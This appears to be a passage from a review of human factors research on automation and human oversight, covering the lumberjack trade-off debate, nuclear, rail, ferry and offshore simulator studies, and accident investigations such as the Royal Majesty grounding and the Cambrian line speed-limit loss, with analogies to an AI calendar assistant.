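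The −0.82 comes from the life-support experiment with three aids. The loss there affected users of the aid that carried out repairs but not users of the one that only recommended actions. That fits a boundary one stage later than the proposed one, between recommending actions and carrying them out. A simple reading is that people fail to learn, or lose, the skills for any part of the work they no longer do, whatever its stage. If so, an assistant that suggests a new time for a meeting may do little harm to its user's ability to rearrange a calendar, while one that does all the rearranging may do more.

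### What the ranks leave out

A tau doesn't measure how much performance people gained or lost. If an experiment compares only two degrees of automation, any statistically significant difference is coded as +1 or −1, however small. The barely significant loss of manual control in the life-support experiment enters the meta-analysis as −0.82. The coding can also hide real effects, since a sizeable difference in a small experiment may not reach significance and so count as a tie.

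A designer needs to know how large the gains and losses are. An aid might save ten seconds on each of 1,000 faults, nearly three hours in total, and then fail once. The plant is still better off with the aid if the failure adds twenty minutes of delay, but worse off if it stops production for a day. In both cases, an experiment could report +1 for routine work and −1 for failure. The meta-analysis is evidence about the direction of the trade-off, but a plant manager would still need to know the size of the losses and how often the aid fails.

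The team looked for other conditions that might strengthen or weaken the trade-off, such as practice, the number of side tasks and the design of the display. They found none, but with so few experiments they could have missed one. None of the eighteen experiments had included automation failures in people's training.

Students took part in fourteen of the eighteen experiments. In their 2020 article *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the lack of real operators in complex settings an obvious drawback of their own meta-analysis. They explain that few such studies existed when they did it in 2013.

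### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, thought the gap was more serious. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their 2018 paper, looks separately at the four experiments that did not use students. More automation went with better routine performance in one and worse in another, and made no significant difference in the other two. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested a return to manual control, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pooled results may be useful for simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but see little basis for applying them to complex plants.

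These four experiments are weak evidence that professionals don't perform worse when they return to manual control. One had six participants and another had three in each condition, so they could have missed large effects. However, all the pooled evidence for such a drop in performance came from students.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear control room and the behaviour of the whole plant. Eight licensed crews of three worked through written procedures, as crews do in a real plant. Each crew worked under four conditions. In one they carried out the procedures by hand, and in the other three a computerised procedure system took over progressively more of the work.

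Each session began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. In the test, sixteen small pilot valves were to open and close, and the crew then checked that every relief valve had closed too. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The right response was to shut a block valve on the same line. Later in the session, a disturbance occurred, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the relief system into action again, so an open relief valve could cool the reactor too fast and let coolant escape. The session had four versions, with different valves and disturbances.

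According to the trade-off, crews with more automated procedures should have handled the stuck valve worse and known less about what was going on. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of automation on how well crews dealt with the failure or on their workload. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation. This effect was large, with automation accounting for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores after adjusting for stable differences between participants.

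The data were much older than the article. In a 2018 slide presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning date the experiment to 2002 and describe two other relevant experiments. In a French simulator, also in 2002, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures and were no worse at handling failures or less aware of the situation, but they were no less busy. However, most of them were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone, and because they did not have to use the procedure system, some may have had little exposure to the automation.

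In 2009, crews at Halden supervised automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which operators were in the loop, and had experts examine the 17 more closely. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the losses they had expected did not occur. The experiment shows that crews mostly kept up with a highly automated start-up, but they never ran the same start-up with less automation, so we don't know whether they would have done even better with more to do.

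### Five objections and a reply

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the stuck-valve experiment. The most important is that the relief valve failed in the simulator, but the procedure system did not. The trade-off concerns automation that stops working or makes mistakes, such as recommending a wrong step or failing to report a critical state of the plant. A more automated aid that works correctly might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so it is no surprise that performance did not fall.

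The objection is right about the hypothesis that the meta-analysis tested, but it is less convincing as a reason to set the experiment aside. When the valve stuck, the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step of the procedure, so the software could not go on and the crew had to work out what to do. This is also closer to the kind of takeover that worried Bainbridge. But the stuck valve gave the crew a visible reason for the stop. An aid that names the wrong valve gives no such warning, and this kind of error misled many of the Berlin volunteers.

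Two of the objections concern what the researchers measured. After each session, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been in connection with the valve failure, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts'. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The scores may therefore partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that nobody has a properly validated measure of situation awareness for process control, and that the meta-analysis had itself counted errors as signs of poor awareness. Both criticisms are fair. The reported rise in awareness is too uncertain to count as a refutation, and the meta-analysis's figure of −0.29 is not precise to two decimal places either.

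The operators' opinions did fit the trade-off. With more automated procedures, they reported more difficulty in working with the automation and in staying in the loop. Automation had substantial effects, accounting for about 41% of the variation in ratings of cooperation and 20% in ratings of out-of-the-loop problems. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings were given too little weight by Jamieson and Skraaning, who answer that the hypothesis is about performance and that operators may have disliked the software because it was new to them. In the Berlin experiments too, people's impressions of an aid were a poor guide to its effects. Still, when licensed operators report that they are losing track of a procedure, a control room designer has reason to investigate even if the crew's results look normal.

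Another objection is that an experiment with only eight crews can easily miss a real loss. Jamieson and Skraaning answer this objection best. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they kept their sceptical conclusion and supported it with a larger analysis that added two more test scenarios from the same series of experiments. Automation again made no significant difference to response times (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this analysis had a 94% chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power). That figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so the analysis could have missed a small loss, but a large loss is unlikely.

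The last objection is that the experiment measured only one side of the trade-off. The 2020 article states that it contains no measure of routine performance. Yet Jamieson and Skraaning had listed the experiment's result under routine performance in their 2018 table and left the column for return to manual empty. The same data thus counted as normal operation in one publication and as failure in the next. Either label is defensible because the valve was broken but the aid worked, and this is a good reason to doubt that the experiment can settle the matter.

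Neither side has run the test that would settle the dispute, in which experienced operators rely for a long time on an aid that then goes wrong. The meta-analysis gives good evidence that more automation helps while it works, and weaker evidence that it leaves newly trained people worse off when it stops. The nuclear experiments give fair evidence that trained crews can handle a fault in the plant equally well with more automated procedures, as long as the procedures are sound. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems", which is too strong a claim to base on an experiment in which the aid never gave bad advice. Wickens and colleagues conclude more modestly that the question remains open for real work settings, and the evidence supports this.

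### Emergency procedures on paper and on screen

A Chinese experiment used the kind of awareness test that Wickens's group had asked for. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulated a burst tube in a steam generator, an accident that can release radioactive coolant if operators respond late or wrongly. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, with three hours of training, each handled the accident three times: with the emergency procedure on paper, with the same pages linked together on a screen, and, in the most automated version, with software that also brought up the readings and equipment each step required. At a random moment in each run, the experimenter froze the screens for three minutes and asked what the plant was doing.

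With more automation, the students performed better and reported less workload, but they knew less about the plant. Their awareness score was 16.5 percentage points lower with the most automated version than with paper. They noticed fewer of the current readings and were worse at predicting what would happen next, although they understood what the readings meant equally well. Qing and colleagues suggest that students with the automated version mainly watched the procedure screen and neglected the other three.

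The software in this experiment only collected and displayed information, and the student still worked through every step of the procedure. Awareness fell anyway, so people can lose track of a process even when automation doesn't act for them. An AI assistant that gathers everything relevant to a decision on one page could have a similar effect, because its user no longer comes across what it left out.

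These students knew less about the plant, whereas the awareness scores of the crews at Halden rose. The two experiments differ in the people, the procedures and the test of awareness, so no one can say which of these explains the different results. The procedure software never failed for the students either, so the experiment does not show whether knowing less would have made them perform worse if it had.

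A newer paper, *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared several degrees of automation in a simulated task of controlling a steam generator. Two of the higher degrees gave the best overall results, which matches the earlier evidence on benefits and what the trade-off predicts for routine work. One of these, called consensual operation, still includes the person's agreement. This suggests that, at least for this task, designers could keep a person's consent in the process and still get most of the benefit.

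### What counts as a failure of automation

The dispute over the stuck valve grew into a wider argument about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined it either too narrowly, as a breakdown in the automation itself, or too broadly, as anything the automation does unexpectedly. They reviewed three aviation incidents that the narrow definition does not cover and proposed a classification with three main groups.

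An *elementary* failure is the loss of a single function. In the overheating pump example, the software that starts the spare pump crashes or loses power. In a *systemic* failure, the software does what its engineers intended, but something it depends on goes wrong. For example, a faulty sensor might report that a healthy pump is overheating, so the software shuts the pump down. Two automatic systems that each work properly might also push the plant in opposite directions. In the third group, the fault lies in how people and automation work together. The software might offer misleading advice, or cause mode confusion by switching into a state the operator cannot see. A relief valve that stops a computerised procedure seems to fit the systemic group. If so, the crews at Halden did face a failure of automation after all.

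van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a complementary classification that treats automation somewhat like a human worker, who may act from skill, follow rules or reason from knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how displays show what the automation is doing, because accidents also happen when automation works as designed.

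A broader definition of automation failure covers more real accidents, but if every bad outcome with automation counts, then "people do worse when automation fails" is true by definition and no experiment could contradict it. Skraaning and Jamieson want a definition broad enough to cover what operators meet in real plants and narrow enough for two laboratories to agree on what they are testing.

Some evidence already suggests that the kind of failure matters. In Berlin, training with missed faults did not help volunteers to catch a wrong diagnosis. Plotting performance against degree of automation as a single curve for all failures would have hidden this. A designer who wants to know how people will cope with an assistant's mistakes therefore needs to specify the kind of mistake.

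The distinction between elementary and systemic failures is especially useful for software that takes initiative. Suppose the calendar assistant moves the supplier call to two o'clock because the supplier's shared calendar shows a free hour, but that calendar is out of date. The assistant has detected a real clash, chosen a sensible remedy and carried it out correctly. It has still caused a problem, and a worker who checked only whether it had done its job properly would find no error in its records.

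Such failures also follow a pattern that people can learn. In most laboratory experiments, the experimenter picks when the aid fails, so volunteers can learn how often it is wrong but not when to expect an error. In a real plant, an operator may learn that a certain sensor drifts in cold weather and watch the automation more closely in winter. An office worker may likewise learn that one supplier never updates a calendar. People with this knowledge could do better than volunteers who face random errors, if the software shows which sources it used. They could also do worse if a long run of good results persuades them that the source is sound.

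Researchers at Halden have begun to test failures of this kind directly. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraning, 2024; also spelled Skraaning) describes a small laboratory where operators work one at a time with a simulated modular reactor and the automation that came with it. In the experiments, they face automatic systems that work against each other or do not detect their own limits. The researchers want to find out how such failures affect operators and safety, and then test ways to help operators deal with them.

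## Simulator studies with railway signallers and ship supervisors

The Halden experiments tested licensed nuclear crews, but the automation kept working and the crews had written procedures to follow. Researchers can test professionals differently by studying railway signallers. A signaller in a control centre sets the route for each train, which also gives its driver permission to proceed. In Britain some signallers do this by hand and others leave most of it to software, so researchers can compare levels of automation already in daily use.

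### Six signallers and a closed platform

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, reports an experiment with six signallers who had each worked for at least five years at the same large London signal box. Staff shortages there limited the number of participants. The signallers used a simulator on which the railway trains recruits, and controlled the same tracks and timetable as in their daily work.

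At the low level of automation, the signaller set every route by hand on a screen. At the medium level, the signaller set up "auto-routes", which send every arriving train along the same path, and cancelled them when a train had to go elsewhere. At the high level, a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) used the timetable to set a route for each train and decide which should go first when two needed the same track. An interlocking, a safety mechanism that prevents conflicting routes, was active throughout, so a poor decision would normally cause delays rather than a collision.

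All three arrangements gather most of the information automatically. Auto-routes mainly carry out routine choices automatically, whereas ARS also analyses the traffic and chooses the routes. Moving from medium to high automation therefore crosses the boundary that Onnasch's team considered critical.

Each signaller worked for half an hour at each level, in varying order. The first fifteen minutes were normal. Then a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it. Every two minutes, signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9. An observer noted whether they sat up to watch the screens, sat back to watch them or did something else. At the end, the simulator scored how well the trains had kept to the timetable.

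| Level | Average score | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (manual) | 75.2% | 4.40 | 5.52 | 22 seconds |
| Medium (auto-routes) | 81.8% | 3.31 | 4.37 | 3 min 56 s |
| High (ARS) | 84.8% | 1.77 | 3.69 | 6 min 5 s |

Signallers did significantly better with either kind of automation than by hand. ARS's three-point advantage over auto-routes could be due to chance, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes. ARS mainly reduced the variation between signallers. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points with ARS, compared with 5.0 with auto-routes and 4.0 by hand. Balfe and colleagues suggest that manual control may have lowered scores because setting routes takes time, not because the signallers made worse decisions. That would explain why auto-routes, which involve no automated decisions,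 produced more than two-thirds of ARS's improvement over manual control.

Workload rose by 1.9 points with ARS when the platform closed, compared with about 1.1 at the other two levels. A signaller who had been routing every train by hand was already involved in the traffic and had to change some routes. With ARS, the signaller went from mostly watching to choosing routes around the blockage, and also had to put electronic "reminders" on signals to stop the software from sending trains to the closed platform. ARS kept routing trains in the rest of the area, so the total workload was still lower than when routing by hand.

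"Clumsy automation" is automation that relieves people most when they have little to do and less when they are busy. Balfe and colleagues think ARS may fit this description, but their figures support only a mild version of the claim. Compared with manual control, ARS lowered the workload rating by 2.6 points in normal running and by 1.8 points after the closure. Signallers rated disrupted running with ARS as easier than normal running under manual control.

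The reminders also gave signallers an easy way to steer ARS, which chooses its own routes, by blocking a signal. Signallers were already known to do this. They spent about 14 seconds of each fifteen-minute period placing reminders with ARS and only two or three seconds at the other levels, although the same platform needed protection each time. Office workers might similarly fill their calendars with fake appointments to keep an assistant from booking the time.

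Signallers hardly ever sat back to watch when they set every route themselves. With ARS they sat back for about six minutes in fifteen on average, though some did so far more than others. When the platform closed they sat up, and then spent about as long in active watching as at the other levels. Balfe and colleagues interpret sitting back as a way to regulate workload while keeping some track of what the automation is doing. It could also be complacency, and we can't tell from posture because it doesn't show what a person has noticed.

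Balfe and colleagues did not test situation awareness because nobody had validated a test for signalling. Such a test might have helped to show whether signallers with ARS had lost track of the traffic and needed to catch up, or simply had more new work to do. The simulator also gave only one score for the whole half hour. If both halves count equally, a signaller who scored 95% before the closure and 75% after it would get the same total as one who scored 85% throughout. The experiment therefore shows that ARS helped over a half hour that included a disruption, but not that it helped during the disruption.

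Six signallers were enough to show the large differences from manual work because each worked at all three levels, but they were too few to establish a modest difference between the medium and high levels. All six came from one signal box. The study also did not measure how often ARS made poor choices after the closure, when its algorithms are least reliable. Real disruptions can last for hours and become more complicated as delays spread.

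The signallers also didn't have to discover the problem, because a researcher told them about it. This made their task easier than having to notice for themselves that the automation could no longer handle the situation.

### Handover and takeover on a passenger ferry

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested both handovers and takeovers in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. In a *handover*, the automation detects a critical event and passes control to the person. In a *takeover*, the person has to detect the event and take control. The machine takes initiative in a handover, since it alerts the person without being asked. Before a takeover, it may give no sign that anything is wrong.

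The 32 participants supervised simulated vessels from a shore control room. Half were qualified navigators and half regularly played video games. The researchers also varied whether participants watched for 5 or 30 minutes before the critical event, supervised one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and worked with or without a decision support system. Everyone completed a handover and then a takeover.

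Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time or without decision support. The longer watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The handover always came first, so participants had some practice before the takeover, and comparing the two directly would mix the effect of the machine's announcement with that of practice.

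Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) give more detail in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. Their data appear to come from the same experiment. The vessel was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an autonomous ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. In the simulated crossing, the ferry detects a boat 40 metres away and slows to a stop to let it pass. This puts the ferry in the path of a second boat, which will hit it unless the supervisor intervenes.

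The ferry example resembles a systemic failure because the software works as its designers intended but cannot deal with two boats at once. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people supervised simulated unmanned cargo ships from shore. The results also suggest that a system built from supposedly reliable parts can still have problems.

Some participants received a warning on the screen when the ferry met more than one boat, and others did not. This seems to be the decision support that Veitch and colleagues describe. The warning turns the task into something close to a handover. The proportion of participants who took control before the collision was as follows:

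| Time until collision | Ferries to supervise | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | Three | 100% | 100% |

When they had a minute to act, everyone took control in time, with or without a warning and regardless of the number of ferries. When they had 20 seconds, the warning and the number of ferries both affected whether they took control in time, and nobody with three ferries and no warning did. The second boat travelled at about 5 knots, so with a 20-second limit it was only about 50 metres away when the danger began.

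These percentages are based on very few people. If the researchers spread the 32 participants evenly over the eight combinations, each percentage describes four people, and one slower person would have changed a result from 100% to 75%. An even spread would also imply six collisions before takeover, but Cheng and colleagues mention ten, so the groups may not have been equal. The large effect of available time is probably not due to chance, but the exact effect of a warning is much less certain.

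A supervisor can avoid the collision only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time available*

A supervisor monitoring three ferries may be looking at the wrong one when danger begins. A warning can help them turn to the right one sooner, but it doesn't necessarily help them work out what to do.

Taking control in time was often not enough. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were still at a safe distance, which they set at the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover was 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. Three sessions ended in a collision after the participant had taken control. Averaged over all conditions, the modelled chance that a participant would both keep a safe distance from the two boats and follow a plan for avoiding them was only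 12%. A log that records only whether a person intervened before the deadline would not show most of these problems.

Seamanship may still be useful, even though navigators and gamers had similar results. Steering a small ferry with a joystick, guided by screens, may suit people who play video games, and 20 seconds leaves little time for professional judgement. Experience could matter more on a large ship in open water, where decisions take longer and depend more on the rules of navigation. The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups, since each had only sixteen people.

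The weak effect of boredom needs similar caution, because even the longer watch lasted only about half an hour, which Bainbridge had noted as the limit on attention. A real supervisor would stay at the desk for much longer.

### Recovering awareness on a drifting platform

People need time to understand a problem even after an alarm has alerted them to it. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, measured this delay in a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a floating vessel, such as a drilling rig, in place by adjusting its thrusters. If a sensor or a thruster fails, the vessel can drift away or drive itself towards a neighbouring platform, and the operator may have little time to stop it.

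Experienced operators were hard to recruit, so the participants were 22 students. They learned to monitor nine readings, including wind strength, wave height, thruster power and distance from the intended position. At the end of each scenario a loud alarm sounded, and the student had to assess the readings and choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. Fixed rules determined the right answer, and the students could consult them throughout.

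In half of the scenarios, the students spent about the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated attention test instead of monitoring. In half of the scenarios, they had an aid that put an arrow beside any reading that had recently risen or fallen significantly, but did not show whether the change was dangerous or what to do about it. Every student worked under all four combinations.

Without the aid, students chose the right response 80% of the time when they had been watching continuously and 58% of the time after an interruption. The aid raised accuracy after an interruption to 78% but did not restore their speed. Students who had been watching continuously without the aid took 14.6 seconds to reach a correct answer. After an interruption, they took 26.4 seconds without the aid and 23.9 seconds with it.

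van der Kleij and colleagues explain the result by dividing recovery into two parts. People first have to remember what they were doing and where the task stood, and then find out what has changed. The arrows helped only with the second part. Most of the delay therefore remained, even though the students knew the task, had the rules in front of them and had been away for only two minutes.

The aid did not help students who had been watching all along. They chose correctly 70% of the time with the arrows and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and rated their workload slightly higher with the arrows. Someone who has just seen a reading change gains little from an arrow that repeats it, and the arrow is one more thing to look at. This suggests that a system should summarise changes when a person returns and otherwise add nothing to the display. Van der Kleij and colleagues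 proposed research on aids that adapt in this way but did not test one.

The students' ratings of their own situation awareness also fell after an interruption and returned to the uninterrupted level with the aid, although such ratings are weaker evidence than the proportion of correct answers. The response times exclude wrong answers, which were more common after an interruption without the aid, so they show how long a successful recovery took, not a typical attempt.

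A student who needs 24 to 26 seconds to respond correctly would be too late for the 20-second ferry scenario. The tasks are too different to combine into a standard, because the ferry supervisors could act on what they saw on the canal, while the students had to check nine numbers against a set of rules. But the comparison shows that a designer needs to know what the person has to work out, and what they were doing beforehand, to choose a warning time.

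### How long a captain needs

In both simulators, the supervisor was already at the controls. On a ship whose crew can rest until the automation calls them, whoever is called must first reach the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, estimated how long this takes by asking captains about a similar existing arrangement. When a junior officer is in charge of the bridge, the ship more or less runs itself from the captain's point of view. The officer calls when something comes up, and the captain arrives without knowing exactly what has happened or how urgent it is.

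The researchers surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command merchant ships. On average, the captains estimated that they would need 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

Wróbel and colleagues also asked captains about particular incidents. In their most recent emergency calls, the captains needed an average of 3.2 minutes to reach the bridge and had 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful ones, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. The captains seem to hurry to the bridge in much the same way each time and judge the urgency once they get there, so they have less time for decisions when the situation is more dangerous.

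The averages leave about five minutes to spare in the most stressful incidents, but a safe design must also allow for slower responses. Nine of the 47 captains said they would need five minutes in an emergency, during which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The longest emergency estimate was ten minutes, more than the average time available in the most stressful incidents.

The captains gave all these figures from memory and may have misjudged how quickly they reacted years ago. The sample is small, and some captains skipped questions. The times also include the captain's trip to the bridge, which a supervisor at a shore desk would not have to make. Earlier studies that Wróbel and colleagues cite put the time at around 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room. The survey is therefore a rough guide to crewed ships and weak evidence about remote supervision.

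The captains' ratings of their information sources apply more widely. In their most stressful incidents, 27 of 37 found the officer's handover effective, and one found it ineffective. Only 18 of 37 found the automatic messages and alarms on the bridge effective, and 11 found them ineffective. An officer can explain what happened and answer questions, whereas an alarm often reports a single reading. The captains had used both sources together, so the survey doesn't show how they would manage with alarms alone, as they would have to on a ship with nobody on the bridge.

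### The price of an earlier warning

The signallers learned of the closed platform at once, the ferry supervisors had 20 or 60 seconds, and the captains usually had several minutes. In each case, the outcome depended on how much time the person had left after learning of the problem. More automation can shorten that time by masking a developing fault, as Bainbridge warned, or lengthen it by detecting the fault before a person would.

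Earlier warnings give a supervisor more time to act, but they can be less accurate because the machine has to predict further ahead. Two boats that are a minute apart will often pass safely, so a ferry that raised the alarm every time would often interrupt its supervisor needlessly. A supervisor with three ferries would suffer most, because each false warning about one ferry draws attention away from the others. None of these experiments varied the timing and accuracy of warnings together.

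An office assistant rarely faces a 20-second deadline, but it can create one for the worker by reporting a problem late. Suppose it notices on Wednesday morning that two of Thursday's meetings clash, spends a day trying to rearrange them without success, and tells the worker two minutes before they start. The worker has to interrupt another task, remember what both meetings were for and choose between them. Telling the worker on Wednesday would have left a day to do this. If the assistant has to hand over late, the captains' answers suggest that its message should resemble an officer's report more than an alarm. It could state which meetings clash, what the assistant has already tried, whether the supplier has replied and how long remains to decide.

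## Accident investigations and studies of people at work

In the simulator experiments, researchers decided when the trouble would start and how much notice the supervisor would get. Accident investigators have no such control, and have to use damage, data logs and interviews to establish what the machines were doing and what people could see at the time. But they study real failures, which happened to people doing their own jobs with lives at stake.

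### The receiver that lost its satellites

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes that lead to Boston. Nobody was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to a bridge log in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the position error began the day before the grounding, within about an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda.

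The ship found its position with a GPS receiver, which the owners had configured to fall back on *dead reckoning* when it lost the satellites. Dead reckoning works out the present position from the last known position and the ship's heading and speed. It does not correct for wind and current, and there was a steady wind from the east-northeast. The receiver had been working this way for about 33 hours when the ship grounded. Over that time, a sideways drift of only half a knot adds up to nearly 17 nautical miles.

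The receiver did signal the change, in four ways:

| What the receiver did | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Gave a series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm | The chirps lasted one second in all |
| Showed "SOL" and "DR" on its own screen for the rest of the voyage | The screen was about three inches high, and every watch officer testified to not having seen the letters |
| Marked its position data as invalid | The autopilot's makers expected a receiver without satellites to send blank data, so the autopilot went on using the positions |
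| Closed an electronic switch that could set off an external alarm | The ship had no alarm connected to the switch |

The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. This check made sense as long as the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver was also estimating from heading and speed, neither estimate accounted for the ship's drift, and the autopilot kept restarting its own estimate from the receiver's. The two therefore agreed until the ship reached the shoal. The radar display, where officers followed their progress, showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track.

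The whole bridge team experienced mode confusion. The officers believed that they had a satellite position when they had an estimate more than a day old. A second receiver on the bridge, which used radio signals from land, showed the true position after the grounding. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, but they didn't know that the GPS had failed.

The officers also trusted the displayed position over evidence from outside the ship, a clear case of automation bias. At about 18:45 the chief officer found a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. He could not see the buoy against the glare of the setting sun, but accepted it as the right one because the displayed position fitted. It was probably a different buoy, which marks the edge of the shoals about 15 miles away. Later, lookouts told the second officer about a yellow light,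 then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. When the master asked whether he had seen the next buoy, he said yes. He later testified that he had not seen it, but had "checked the GPS and was on track".

The officers had seen the receiver lose its satellites before, and knew what the letters on its screen meant. During these losses, which they called "chopping", the map on the radar display jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. A few minutes later everything was normal again. This experience may have misled them into expecting any loss of satellites to be obvious and short.

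The autopilot's manufacturer had foreseen part of the problem, warning in the manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It suggested automating the supervision as a next step. But the 200-metre alarm was already a form of automatic supervision, and it failed because it depended on the thing it was supposed to check.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's inaction, the company's training and the design of the bridge system. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no formal course. An AI assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it lost access to a supplier's calendar and carried on with a saved copy. A message at the moment of the change would be easy to miss, like the chirps. The worker needs to see "based on Monday's copy" next to the proposed meeting time.

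### Speed limits that disappeared in a restart

Since 2011, a computer in the control centre at Machynlleth has sent each train on the Cambrian lines in Wales its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. The driver sees both on a screen in the cab, as there are no signals beside the track. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how this system lost seven temporary speed limits on the night of 19 October 2017. All seven slowed trains near level crossings to give people time to see a train coming and get across.

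Just after 23:00, the computer restarted itself. Its programmers had designed it to do this whenever it could not resolve a conflict between trains' permissions, and it restarted this way ten to twelve times a year. A restart erased the temporary speed limits from the computer's memory, so a second computer had to send them again. This time the second computer sent nothing, probably because its database had become corrupted.

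Before trains could run again, the signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list, then click a button to unlock the system. The screen showed every limit with a green flag, meaning it was in force. The button was active, which should have been impossible if the limits were missing. The signallers followed the procedure and reopened the line.

The part of the software that should have sent the limits also updated the signallers' screen. When it failed, the screen kept showing the flags from before the restart. The designers had relied on the signallers' check because the second computer did not reach the required level of safety without it. That check needed to be independent of the upload, but both depended on the same part of the software.

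Suppose the upload fails in one restart out of 1,000, and the screen is wrong, for unrelated reasons, in one out of 1,000. Both then go wrong together only once in a million restarts. If one fault causes both, they go wrong together once in 1,000 restarts, and the check catches none of these failures, however carefully the signallers carry it out.

The next morning, three trains ran over the line and their drivers reported nothing. The fourth went at about 80 km/h through a section limited to 30 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the display. A technician then found that no train was receiving the speed limits. Nobody was hurt.

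All the drivers should have known about the limits from their weekly notices, and the rules required them to report any missing from the screen. RAIB notes that drivers may trust the cab display over what they remember from the notices. The three who said nothing may have assumed that a limit not shown on the display no longer applied. RAIB did not treat this as a cause, because the system should have been safe without relying on anyone's memory, but one driver's report was the only check that worked.

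Signs of the fault had appeared in the control centre. After a normal restart, the flags disappear and return one by one as the second computer sends each limit. That night they would all have come back at once, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for this. An error message also appeared briefly on a terminal in a normally unstaffed equipment room, and neither the signallers' training nor the manual explained what it meant.

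A French high-speed line was to use the same product, but the people who would have had to check the limits after a restart worked in a different place from the signallers. To avoid that inconvenience, engineers changed the system so that a restart no longer wiped the limits. The supplier considered the same change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers could check the screen, so it left the weakness in the system.

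After the incident, the control centre began to follow each restart with a second one and to check the limits with a separate data logger. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know. The investigators also recommended a technical change so that signallers would no longer have to check the limits. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the rail regulator, lists that recommendation as closed.

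An approval prompt can have the same weakness as the signallers' screen if the agent that did the work also writes the summary for the user to approve. If the calendar assistant has wrongly recorded that the supplier accepted two o'clock, the prompt will repeat the error, and even a careful reader won't notice it. Only the supplier's own message would reveal the mistake, so a link to that message is more useful than a longer summary.

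### Too many alarms at a refinery

Operators can also receive more warnings than they can use. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists an excessive number of alarms among the failings because it made the operators' emergency response less effective. The control panel graphics also did not give them the overview of the process they needed.

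An *alarm flood* like this can develop even if every alarm is justified, because one serious disturbance can upset many readings at once. Suppose that an operator needs ten seconds to read an alarm and decide whether it matters, and so can handle six a minute. If 20 arrive every minute, 140 are waiting after ten minutes, and an operator who takes them in order will need more than 23 minutes to reach the newest one. Taking them in a better order requires some idea of what is happening in the plant as a whole, and an overview could have helped with that.

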